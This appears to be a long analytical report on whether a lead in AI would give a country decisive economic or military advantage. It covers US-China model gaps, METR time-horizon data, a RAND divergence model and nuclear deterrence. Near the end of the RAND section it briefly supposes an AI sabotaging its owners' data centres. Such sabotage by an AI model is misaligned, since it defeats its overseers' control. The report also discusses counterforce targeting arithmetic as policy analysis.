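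The Pentagon has usually been much slower. Replicator had delivered only hundreds of its planned thousands of drones by the deadline in August 2025. Most cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. The army spent more than a decade pairing Apache helicopters with an ageing drone called the Shadow, and some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. In 2024 the captain of an American warship fighting the Houthis in Yemen postponed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

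Steckler sorts the causes of such delays into eight barriers: technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and human oversight. He thinks a total war against a country like China would quickly remove most of the political and bureaucratic ones. But the war would not supply the batteries, rare earths or basic chips that America can't make, or give units time to learn new ways of fighting. So he expects the equipment and training an army has when war begins to matter far more than what it improvises afterwards.

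### If AI can do the adopting

In all these cases, people had to learn the new technology and reorganise their work around it. An electric motor could not redesign a factory or train its workers, but a sufficiently capable AI might do both, which would break the pattern that Ding found. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies.

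In the model of software releases, if AI could do 90 per cent of the work of releasing a program, including review and testing, in almost no time, releases would rise tenfold. If it could do 99 per cent, they would rise a hundredfold. The increase therefore depends mainly on how much of the work AI can't do or people won't let it do, and small differences in that share have large effects.

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that AI will do much more of this work. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, because they thought the companies were close to automating it fully. IFP, a Washington think tank, assessed the argument and found evidence of rapid progress. The employees' letter is more credible than advertising because it asked for limits on their own industry. However,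 AI research is mostly done on computers, so automating it is weak evidence of how soon AI could reorganise a shipyard.

In May, Google said that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $916 in computing fees. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, pointed out that the supposedly single prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had not released the code. But they accepted that there was growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI learned to improve itself.

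They still expect the main limits to be laws, liability and the need for real-world testing, rather than the AI itself. Governments can relax some of these limits if they are frightened enough. Ukraine cut its approval time for unmanned systems from between one and two years to as little as two weeks. It could do so because the drones were cheap and soldiers stopped using the bad ones, a method that would work poorly for submarines.

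Narayanan and Kapoor also make an exception for attackers, who they say can cause harm without going through slow organisational change (*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, 2026). The same is true of a government's hackers and codebreakers, so diffusion theory is weakest for them, though Narayanan and Kapoor expect rival states to match the best models within months.

For most other weapons, abundant intelligence would leave physical resources comparatively scarce. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, the US military academy, argues that after AGI the constraints on new weapons would include laboratories, production lines and test ranges. Even if robots could eventually build these, existing industry would have to build the first robots, and China has more of that industry than the United States.

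A government in a hurry could also skip some testing. During the Second World War, the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before finishing its tests, and lost more of the aircraft to engine trouble than to enemy fire. A B-29 dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, so American commanders may well have thought the haste worthwhile.

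## Whether a lead would last and widen

The best Chinese models have been about half a year behind the best American ones since 2023. If the lead stays at half a year, the leader has little time to use it. If it grows, it could eventually become as large as the one Aschenbrenner imagined. Whether it grows depends on how easily followers can copy the leader and how much each generation of AI helps to build the next.

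### How many months behind

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, came closer in early 2026, when Epoch AI found the best of them four months behind the best closed models on average.

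CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, published a less flattering evaluation in May 2026. People discussed it online under the heading *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*. One commenter inferred that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public tests and that the model did worse on tests it had not seen. The commenter also offered a less charitable reading, that American models do best on tests only the American government can run, and thought a Chinese evaluation might well find the opposite.

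scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the answer also depends on how the evaluator measures the gap. Suppose an American company releases a model that scores 100 in January and one that scores 110 in July, and a Chinese company releases one that scores 105 in October. The Chinese company is nine months behind if measured from the January model, three if measured from the July model, and six if measured from April, when a smooth line through the American scores reaches 105. scaling01 prefers the line, but all three methods are defensible, so estimates may differ by a few months only because of the method used.

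These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have stronger models they haven't released. Chinese companies may be holding models back too, but if the Americans are holding back more, their real lead is longer than the public one.

### How followers catch up

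Chinese companies have stayed this close with far less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two of the better-known Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is probably followers' most effective shortcut. DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1 model, using its answers to train several smaller models from Alibaba. On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent. A distilled model of almost the same size scored 62.1, and one about 25 times smaller scored 33.8, not much better than the 25 expected from guessing. Distillation therefore copies a good part of a model's ability, but the follower still needs a large model to train.

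Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, doesn't take much data. About four billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) were enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's answers, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower get close to the frontier with several times less compute, but not ten times less. Distillation works only on models that the follower can use, so a company or government could prevent it by keeping its best model to itself, but it would lose the revenue from selling access.

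Followers can also copy ideas. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several rivals had their own within months, sometimes with several times less compute. OpenAI had published little about how o1 worked, but it had shown rivals that such a model was possible and where to put their effort.

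But a company copying a new method would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, even if it understood the method on the day of its release. The leaders also read the followers' papers and can hire their staff. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there.

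Open-weight models help countries behind the leader keep up. A country with enough chips but no AI industry can download a model about four months behind the best public ones, so the leader may not be much further ahead of India or Brazil than it is of China. This could change if developers stopped releasing open models. Alibaba has been releasing fewer, and Meta has changed its mind about them more than once.

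Theft is the fastest way to close a lead. A spy who copied a frontier model's weights would give their side that model's abilities overnight, and the leading laboratories probably couldn't stop a determined state from trying. The thief would still need chips to run the model and to train the next one. Thieves also take knowledge that stays useful longer than any model. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI supercomputers while he was setting up a company in China.

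Epoch AI concludes that compute matters more than any of these shortcuts, and thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years while American export controls limit China's chip supply. After that, the gap will depend on how quickly China learns to make its own chips. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu, has said that the gap may be widening.

### What half a year is worth

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a leader *m* months ahead would have a time horizon 2^(*m*/3.6) times as long as its rival's. The longest horizon of any public model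 on METR's new, harder tasks is 27 hours.

| Lead | Leader's horizon as a multiple of the follower's | Follower's horizon if the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 | 12.5 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 7 hours |
| 14 months | 14.8 | 1.8 hours |

With a six-month lead, the leader's AI can do a job that takes a person more than three working days, while the follower's can do a job that takes one day. The same lead used to produce a smaller gap. METR's first estimate, for 2019 to early 2025, was that the length of job AI can do doubled every seven months, and at that rate the leader's AI could do jobs only 1.8 times as long as the follower's. A follower can therefore stay the same number of months behind while the difference in what the two models can do keeps growing.

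The threefold figure holds up fairly well as a measurement. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the calculation to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, which would put the threefold figure for a six-month lead between about 2.9 and 3.6. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

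Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, asked whether multiplying a model's time horizon by a given factor is equally hard at every length. It isn't for short tasks, because a model that can handle three minutes of human work can nearly handle 30. Above half an hour, equal multiples are about equally hard to achieve, so a threefold lead at today's horizons is probably real. But the data came from METR's older tasks, few of which were as long as the ones that matter now.

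The value of the threefold lead outside the tests is harder to judge. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are tidier than real work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The people timed for comparison also lacked the background knowledge that an employee has. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do a day of somebody's job.

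Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons of this kind with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own researchers' use of AI. For tasks that the AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the horizons he estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend would predict. If real work is that much harder, the leader and the follower are further from replacing people than the tests suggest, and the leader gains less from being ahead.

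### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

A lead would probably widen fastest if AI did much of the work of improving AI. Until recently, the evidence that this is happening came mostly from AI companies' own staff. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. It found the survey weak evidence because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment, METR found that experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower.

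Anthropic then gave METR unusual access to its internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. In November METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

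Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of it could be interpreted in more than one way. The analysis of bottlenecks was among the parts removed. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws the graph that METR did publish and finds that it also fits a one-off jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. A rival can buy more chips to match a jump that comes from building a bigger model, so it matters how much of the twofold increase was a jump.

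The increase in code is weaker evidence of faster research than it looks. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing for himself, argued that AI could greatly increase the amount of code at Anthropic while speeding up research much less, though he says some of his colleagues disagree. The other steps in research may take as long as before, as with software releases, and the models are weaker at steps that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff thought none of the designs were useful.

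AI is probably speeding up AI research at the leading companies, though the effect could be anywhere from slight to very large. Chinese developers have coding agents too, but far fewer chips to run them on. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

Such a change would be slow to appear in the monthly estimates of China's lag. Suppose American companies doubled their speed in October 2025 while Chinese companies, seven months behind, kept their old pace. For the next seven months the Chinese would be reaching levels the Americans had passed before speeding up, so they would still appear seven months behind. The lag would begin to lengthen only after May 2026 and would reach ten months by November. Epoch AI's four-month figure for open models covers only the period up to May, so it is weak evidence that the gap isn't widening.

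### A model of a lead that feeds itself

RAND's report on decisive economic advantage is the most careful attempt to work out when a lead would widen. In it, Sytsma models a leading bloc and a following bloc, and assumes that both have AI that can do any job a person can. The blocs differ in the quality of their technology (Δx), how widely they have deployed it (Δz), and their hardware, such as chips and data centres (Δh). Together these gaps produce an income gap, Δy. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means that the blocs are level, 1 means that the leader has about 2.7 times as much, and 4.6 means that it has a hundred times as much.

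At the start the leader has a temporary advantage in all three. Once that fades, the gaps change each year as follows:

Change in Δx = λx × Δx + β × Δz

Change in Δz = ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × (Δz − Δh)

Change in Δh = μ × Δy + λh × Δh

The term with τ applies only when the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap, meaning the leader has more uses for AI than chips to run it on. In that case the leader learns only from the AI it can run, so Δh replaces Δz in the first line.

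| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How the technology gap changes by itself: negative if rivals catch up, positive if better AI builds still better AI | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider deployment improves the technology, through experience and data | 0 to 1 |
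| ρ | How much better technology widens deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income turns into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |

The lead always widens if λx is positive, which is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion. More surprisingly, a lead can also widen when λx is negative and rivals are steadily catching up.

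Suppose first that hardware is plentiful. A technology gap of 1 pushes the deployment gap up by ρ a year, and the deployment gap stops growing when it reaches ρ divided by the size of λz. A deployment gap of that size pushes the technology gap up by β times as much, while rivals' catching up pulls it down by the size of λx. The push is stronger than the pull when

β × ρ > λx × λz

Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. Both numbers on the right are negative, so their product is positive.

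When hardware is scarce, the leader has to turn its extra income into chips before it can deploy more AI. If investment responds quickly to income, the lead widens when

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

The second μ appears because extra hardware raises income, which pays for more hardware. The next table shows the calculation for three of Sytsma's illustrative cases, all with λx, λz and λh equal.

| | Scaling wall | Stable gap | Development flywheel |
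|---|---|---|---|
| λx, λz and λh | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| β | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| ρ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| μ | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| β × ρ against λx × λz | 0.005 < 0.0625 | 0.08 > 0.0225 | 0.81 > 0.04 |
| β × μ against λx × (λh + μ) | 0.0005 < 0.06 | 0.01 < 0.015 | 0.09 > 0.02 |

In the scaling wall scenario, AI stops improving much with more compute, and each gap would halve in under three years if left alone. The lead fails both tests by a wide margin and disappears. It passes both in the development flywheel scenario, where the logarithm of the gap doubles about every four and a half years even when hardware is scarce.

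The stable gap is the closest to the present situation, with a moderate lead and scarce chips. It passes the first test and fails the second, so only a shortage of hardware keeps the lead from widening. Despite the name, the equations imply that the gap halves about every 32 years, which is slow enough to look stable over the 20 years of the simulation. If the leader put somewhat more of its extra income into hardware, raising μ from 0.05 to 0.065, the lead would begin to widen instead. American technology companies' recent spending on data centres is the kind of investment that would raise μ.

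### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges above. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment was either fast or slow.

The gap closed in 20 to 24 per cent of the runs, depending on the head start and the speed of investment. In 39 to 62 per cent, the leader was at least a hundred times richer than the follower within 20 years. A longer head start made such an extreme gap more likely but hardly changed how often the gap closed. The remaining 16 to 38 per cent also count as decisive economic advantages because the gap was widening. But in those runs the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's, which few governments would regard as defeat.

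Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) included an intelligence explosion and took about ten years on average to reach that gap. Another 80 came from reinvestment in hardware. Only two came from the flywheel alone, because a leader that deploys AI quickly soon runs short of chips.

Sytsma then let the follower resist once the leader was five times richer. The stronger of two policies, "full-stack denial", combined limits on advanced chips with measures to slow the leader's investment in hardware. At full strength it prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of the cases with one. When it failed in those cases, it delayed the gap by little more than a year. Starting earlier helped, but strong denial still prevented the gap in only about a quarter of the explosion cases.

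This tests what the weaker side could do, so it doesn't show whether Washington's controls on chips for China will work. It is also hard to see how the weaker side would carry it out. China could withhold rare earths from the United States, but it could not cut off the supply of advanced chips, except perhaps by blockading or attacking Taiwan.

### How much depends on one number

These percentages depend heavily on an assumption built into the simulations, so they are not forecasts. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive in 62.5 per cent of the draws and so made self-reinforcing progress more likely than not from the start.

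The published counts allow a rough correction. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of them, or 78 per cent, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so runs, only 82 (about 5 per cent) reached one, and more than half ended with the gap closed. Someone who thinks there is one chance in five that λx is positive should therefore expect a hundredfold gap in about 20 per cent of cases. At even odds, the figure would be about 42 per cent.

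The upper limit of 0.50 is partly a guess. Sytsma started from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast, and chose four. Software now improves by about 1.4 a year in logarithmic terms, so a fourfold speed-up would give the leader an extra 4.2 a year. Sytsma then assumed that half of software progress counts towards the quality of a country's technology and that a quarter of the leader's gain survives copying by rivals, which gives 0.53. If only a tenth survived, it would be 0.21. The estimate also describes a gap that grows by a fixed amount each year, whereas in the simulations the gap grows in proportion to its size, which makes very large gaps easier to reach.

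Sytsma acknowledges that no evidence supports the ranges for β and ρ. This matters more for the claim that a lead could become decisive without an explosion than for the explosion cases.

λx could be positive or negative. METR's findings suggest that better AI helps its owner build better AI, which raises λx, while the rapid copying of reasoning models lowers it. The lag has stayed between four and 14 months since 2023, which suggests that copying has roughly kept pace so far, but for most of that period AI was not yet doing much of the research.

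If the blocs began level, the leader would also have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for 20 years to open a hundredfold gap. China outgrew the United States by about seven points a year in its fastest decades. The model leaves out constraints that could slow a leader as it gets richer, such as a shortage of land or minerals. It also doesn't make catching up easier as the gap grows, although a country that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that adding this catch-up effect would turn many of the endless divergences into very large but finite gaps.

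The model also leaves out trade. A leader that sold its AI abroad, as American companies do now, would raise both sides' incomes and might give the follower less reason to build its own AI models. The model has only two blocs, so the follower has no allies to pool chips and researchers with. Appendices to the report relax the assumption that AI can replace people in every job, which changes the timing and size of the gaps but doesn't rule out a decisive advantage.

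Finally, Sytsma assumes that AI always does what its owners want. A leader could lose its whole head start if its AI sabotaged its data centres, or if it had to switch the AI off for six months to find out whether the AI would sabotage them.

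## Whether nuclear deterrence would still hold

Even a hundredfold gap in income might not let a rich country dictate to a poor one that could destroy its cities. The combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries have failed to make Kim Jong Un give up his nuclear weapons. Kim relies on a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Against a country with this capability, a lead in AI would be decisive only if it removed the ability to retaliate.

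James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, thinks a country with AGI might take marginal territory from a nuclear power but could not safely march on its capital. His argument appears in a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). A nuclear power can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon compares older conflicts between great powers to wrestling matches, which depend on strength and skill, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker country can win if it cares more about the prize, as a government defending its own survival usually would.

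Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed how AI might undermine nuclear deterrence in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, and in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. AI could help an attacker destroy its rival's weapons before launch, shoot down any that survive, or cut off the rival's leaders from their launch crews. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will make any of these methods reliable, because the attacker would have to succeed almost completely on the first attempt.

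### What survives a 95 per cent strike

If an attacker destroys 95 per cent of a country's 1,000 warheads, 50 remain. The table shows how many warheads would survive in three hypothetical arsenals.

| Share destroyed | Arsenal of 300 | Arsenal of 1,000 | Arsenal of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 95% | 15 | 50 | 150 |
| 99% | 3 | 10 | 30 |

Glaser (2025) estimates in *The End of MAD?* that tens or low hundreds of warheads could destroy a society. By that standard, a strike that destroyed 95 per cent of the middle arsenal would still be a catastrophe for the attacker. The victim can also offset improvements in the attacker's ability to destroy its warheads by building more of them. If the attacker goes from destroying 90 per cent of the arsenal to destroying 95 per cent, and the victim doubles its arsenal, the same number of warheads survive.

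Averages make the attacker's task look easier than it is. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 separate launchers has only about a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying them all. For a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, it would need a success rate of about 99.9 per cent against each. Some misses would also be much worse than others. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could leave the victim with a fifth of the middle arsenal.

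Strategists disagree about whether being able to destroy nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons would give a country any advantage. Most academics think the surviving weapons would deter the attacker just as well as the original arsenal. American governments have long preferred "damage limitation", because they believe that losing two cities is far better than losing 20 and that an enemy who knows this will take American threats more seriously. If those governments are right, AI could improve Washington's bargaining position well before it made a disarming strike possible. But the president would still have to risk two cities in every serious dispute, so he would not be able to impose his will on China.

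### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy because they are difficult to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly search by listening, and modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009. AI could help find them by picking out faint sounds from background noise and combining them with other clues, such as disturbances in the earth's magnetic field and the slight surface wakes that radar satellites sometimes detect.

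*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites Chinese researchers who estimated how far away American sonar could hear a slow Chinese submarine in the strait between Okinawa and Miyako. They estimated 1 to 6 kilometres for an array towed behind a ship, and 5 to 63 kilometres for a very large one on the seabed. A ship that could hear submarines 6 kilometres away and moved at 10 kilometres an hour would search 120 square kilometres an hour. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres. One ship would need about 28 years to search 30 million of them, and a hundred ships would need more than three months. If AI doubled the range, these times would only halve. American submarines are also probably harder to hear than Chinese ones.

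The submarines also keep moving, possibly into areas that the hunters have already searched. If the hunters and submarines both move at random, searching an area equal to the whole ocean gives about a 63 per cent chance of finding a given submarine, and searching three times that area gives a 95 per cent chance. Even after the longer search, the chance of having found all of ten submarines would be only 60 per cent, assuming the hunters never lost one after finding it. A more sensitive detector would find submarines sooner but raise more false alarms, a trade-off that AI can improve but not remove.

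Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to find than American ones, so they tend to stay near home, where aircraft, ships and mines can protect them. An American submarine that enters these waters can be found while it searches for its target. If the defender's sensors would find it three times as fast as it would find the target, it has a three-in-four chance of being found first. The defender can improve its odds by putting more sensors on the seabed. It can also play recordings of its own submarines to create false targets, and Russia seems to be developing an underwater drone that can act as a decoy. The United States had 96 attack submarines for such hunts in 1985 and 50 in 2022.

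Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (*International Security*), examined quantum sensors, satellites, new acoustic methods and AI as ways to detect submarines. He found that only AI applied to listening sonar would improve detection, and only gradually, and he thinks a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. In an earlier Australian National University study, *Transparent Oceans?*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues thought the task of hiding submarines from future detectors might prove "insuperable". Sanchez's finding fits the physics better, but navies keep their best results secret. Horowitz (2026) described China's own "Transparent Oceans" programme to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission and called his own conclusions tentative because so little about it is public.

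### Finding trucks and hitting silos

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, and AI would more clearly help an attacker find these. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and software can learn to recognise the trucks from photographs of military parades. It could then greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search and bomb.

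A truck carrying a nuclear missile can keep moving after a satellite has seen it. Suppose a warhead arrives 15 minutes after the last sighting and wrecks any truck within 3 kilometres. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of 314 square kilometres, which would take about 11 warheads to cover. At 80 kilometres an hour, the attacker would need about 44. The attacker would need fewer where there are few roads, and far fewer if satellites could follow the truck continuously and redirect the missile in flight. But the defender can make the truck harder to track without advanced AI. The driver can hide in tunnels, move under cloud or at night, or travel among dummy trucks, and Thomas MacDonald, formerly of Carnegie, notes that the defender could hang netting over the roads.

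AI helps an attacker less against silos, because the attacker already knows where they are and needs only accurate missiles. The defender's cheapest way to protect its silo-based missiles is to launch them before the attacker's warheads land, which increases the danger of starting a war over a false alarm.

An attacker would have to destroy submarines, trucks and silos at nearly the same time without having rehearsed the whole operation against a real enemy. Edward Geist of RAND thinks that combining the data needed for such an attack may be impossible for any computer, and that AI could help defenders deceive an attacker. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would call the problem impossible.

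### Shooting down the survivors

An attacker that left a few missiles intact might try to intercept them. Donald Trump said in 2025 that Golden Dome, his planned missile shield, would cost $175 billion, according to PBS News. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) now estimates that such a system would cost nearly $1.2 trillion and include 7,800 interceptors in space, which could engage only ten missiles at once (The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*). That many are needed partly because they have to orbit low, which would leave most in the wrong place when missiles launched. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that atmospheric drag could bring them down within five years. The CBO expects the system to cope with an attack by North Korea but says a full-scale attack by a major power could overwhelm it, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

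The space layer accounts for about 60 per cent of the CBO's total cost estimate, or roughly $72 billion for each missile it could engage at once. An intercontinental missile costs at most a few hundred million dollars. AI would have to make the space layer more than a hundred times cheaper before it cost less than the extra missiles needed to overwhelm it. Tom Karako of CSIS points out that the CBO had to guess how many interceptors the government would want, so these figures are rough.

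AI could help predict a missile's path and distinguish warheads from decoys. But it would need good data on the enemy's decoys, and the enemy can hide them or mislead observers during tests. Even perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a range of thousands of miles, and Fearon suggests that a frightened state might smuggle small weapons into its enemy's cities the way traffickers smuggle drugs.

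Missile defence is more useful after a successful first strike. If only five missiles survived, the system the CBO costed could engage them all, although some might still get through. So Russia and China can reasonably worry about a shield even though it could never stop their full arsenals.

### Cutting the link between leaders and weapons

Hacking is the most uncertain of the three routes, and the one at which AI has improved fastest. The American system for nuclear command has more than 150 parts, including radars, satellites and command posts, and some of them surely have flaws. An attacker that blinded a rival's early-warning system or delayed its orders would have more time to find the rival's submarines and missile trucks.

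Delay would not be enough by itself. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and governments use separate networks with different software. They can disconnect the most important systems from outside networks, and Fearon proposes backing up encrypted messages with printed tables of random codes. Codes used only once would not depend on the mathematics that AI weakened in 2026. An attacker can't test its malware on the real network, because the victim might mistake the test for the start of a war. Even a completely successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to order a launch if its leaders were dead.

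### If AI makes weapons cheap

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the best case that these protections will fail. Pimpale thinks they have held because overcoming them cost too much, and that AI could cut the cost of military equipment tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford satellites that search the oceans with radar and lasers, underwater drones to follow the submarines they find, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. More accurate missiles could use smaller warheads, so a first strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions, which might make leaders less reluctant to order one.

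His own figures suggest a smaller saving. At two American rocket companies, research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending, and most of the rest goes on producing and launching rockets. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, costs would fall two- or threefold. A tenfold fall would require much cheaper production too. Pimpale expects production to get somewhat cheaper, because factories employ many engineers and because testing and design make up much of the price of components. But for costs to fall tenfold, AI would also have to do a great deal of physical work. Stefanick also found no evidence that satellites can reliably search the open ocean for deep, slow submarines.

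A bigger problem for Pimpale's argument is that the leader would need years to build these systems, and its rivals could watch the satellites go up. China's AI has been about seven months behind America's, so by the time the United States finished, Chinese engineers would probably have AI at least as good as the AI that designed the system. The argument works only if the lead is much longer or grows quickly.

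Software that reads existing intelligence better is more worrying because it could improve quickly and in secret. Winter-Levy calls the result a "window of vulnerability", a period in which the leader gets better at finding weapons faster than its rival gets better at hiding them. The United States had something like this between the 1960s and the 1980s, when it was good at tracking noisy Soviet submarines, though never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union. A rival that doesn't know about the improvement has no reason to adapt, but secrecy also gives the leader little chance to confirm that its software works, so a president who ordered a first strike would risk losing several cities if the untested software was wrong.

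### The danger of believing it

A government that thought a rival's AI could find its missiles might build more of them, keep them on higher alert, or let junior officers launch them if headquarters were destroyed, even if its missiles were still safe. All of these make deterrence more secure but increase the chance of an accident. Horowitz (2026), writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, expects that states less confident of their ability to retaliate will be more likely to use AI in ways that could escalate a war at machine speed.

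*Averting AI Armageddon* (Stokes et al., CNAS, 2025) describes how China's nuclear build-up has replaced the American-Russian contest with a less stable one among three powers. A weapon one country builds to threaten another may frighten the third. Existing agreements cover only part of the problem. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that governments have not defined what it means to keep a human "in the loop" for a nuclear launch, and a human who has five minutes to decide with an AI's advice may satisfy the principle without adding much safety.

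Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think the case for racing is weaker whether or not deterrence survives AGI. If AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner will not rule the others, and if it threatens deterrence, everyone is in more danger. Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection, adds that a state could start a preventive war merely because it falsely believes a rival is about to become safe from retaliation.

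### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want to use states' fear of a rival's superintelligence to keep the peace. They expect a state to sabotage any rival that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because the AI would endanger that state whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. Spies could corrupt the AI's training data, hackers could damage a data centre's cooling or power supply, and missiles could destroy the building. If every state knows this, none should try to build a superintelligence that gives it dominance. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM) and think it already exists, because data centres are hard to protect. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and could bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars.

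They don't expect the standoff to last for decades. In the meantime, they want states to say which provocations would lead to which attacks, put data centres far from cities, leave them unfortified, and allow inspections. AI inspectors might one day check a site and report only whether it complied with the rules.

Critics doubt that a rival could see a dangerous project in time. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often the same technology, so checking on it would expose a country's military and commercial secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies would take only an undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in the office messaging program Slack. That is plausible given the laboratories' poor security. But it means that MAIM works only while their security stays poor, and almost everyone who wants America to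 win the race also wants to improve it.

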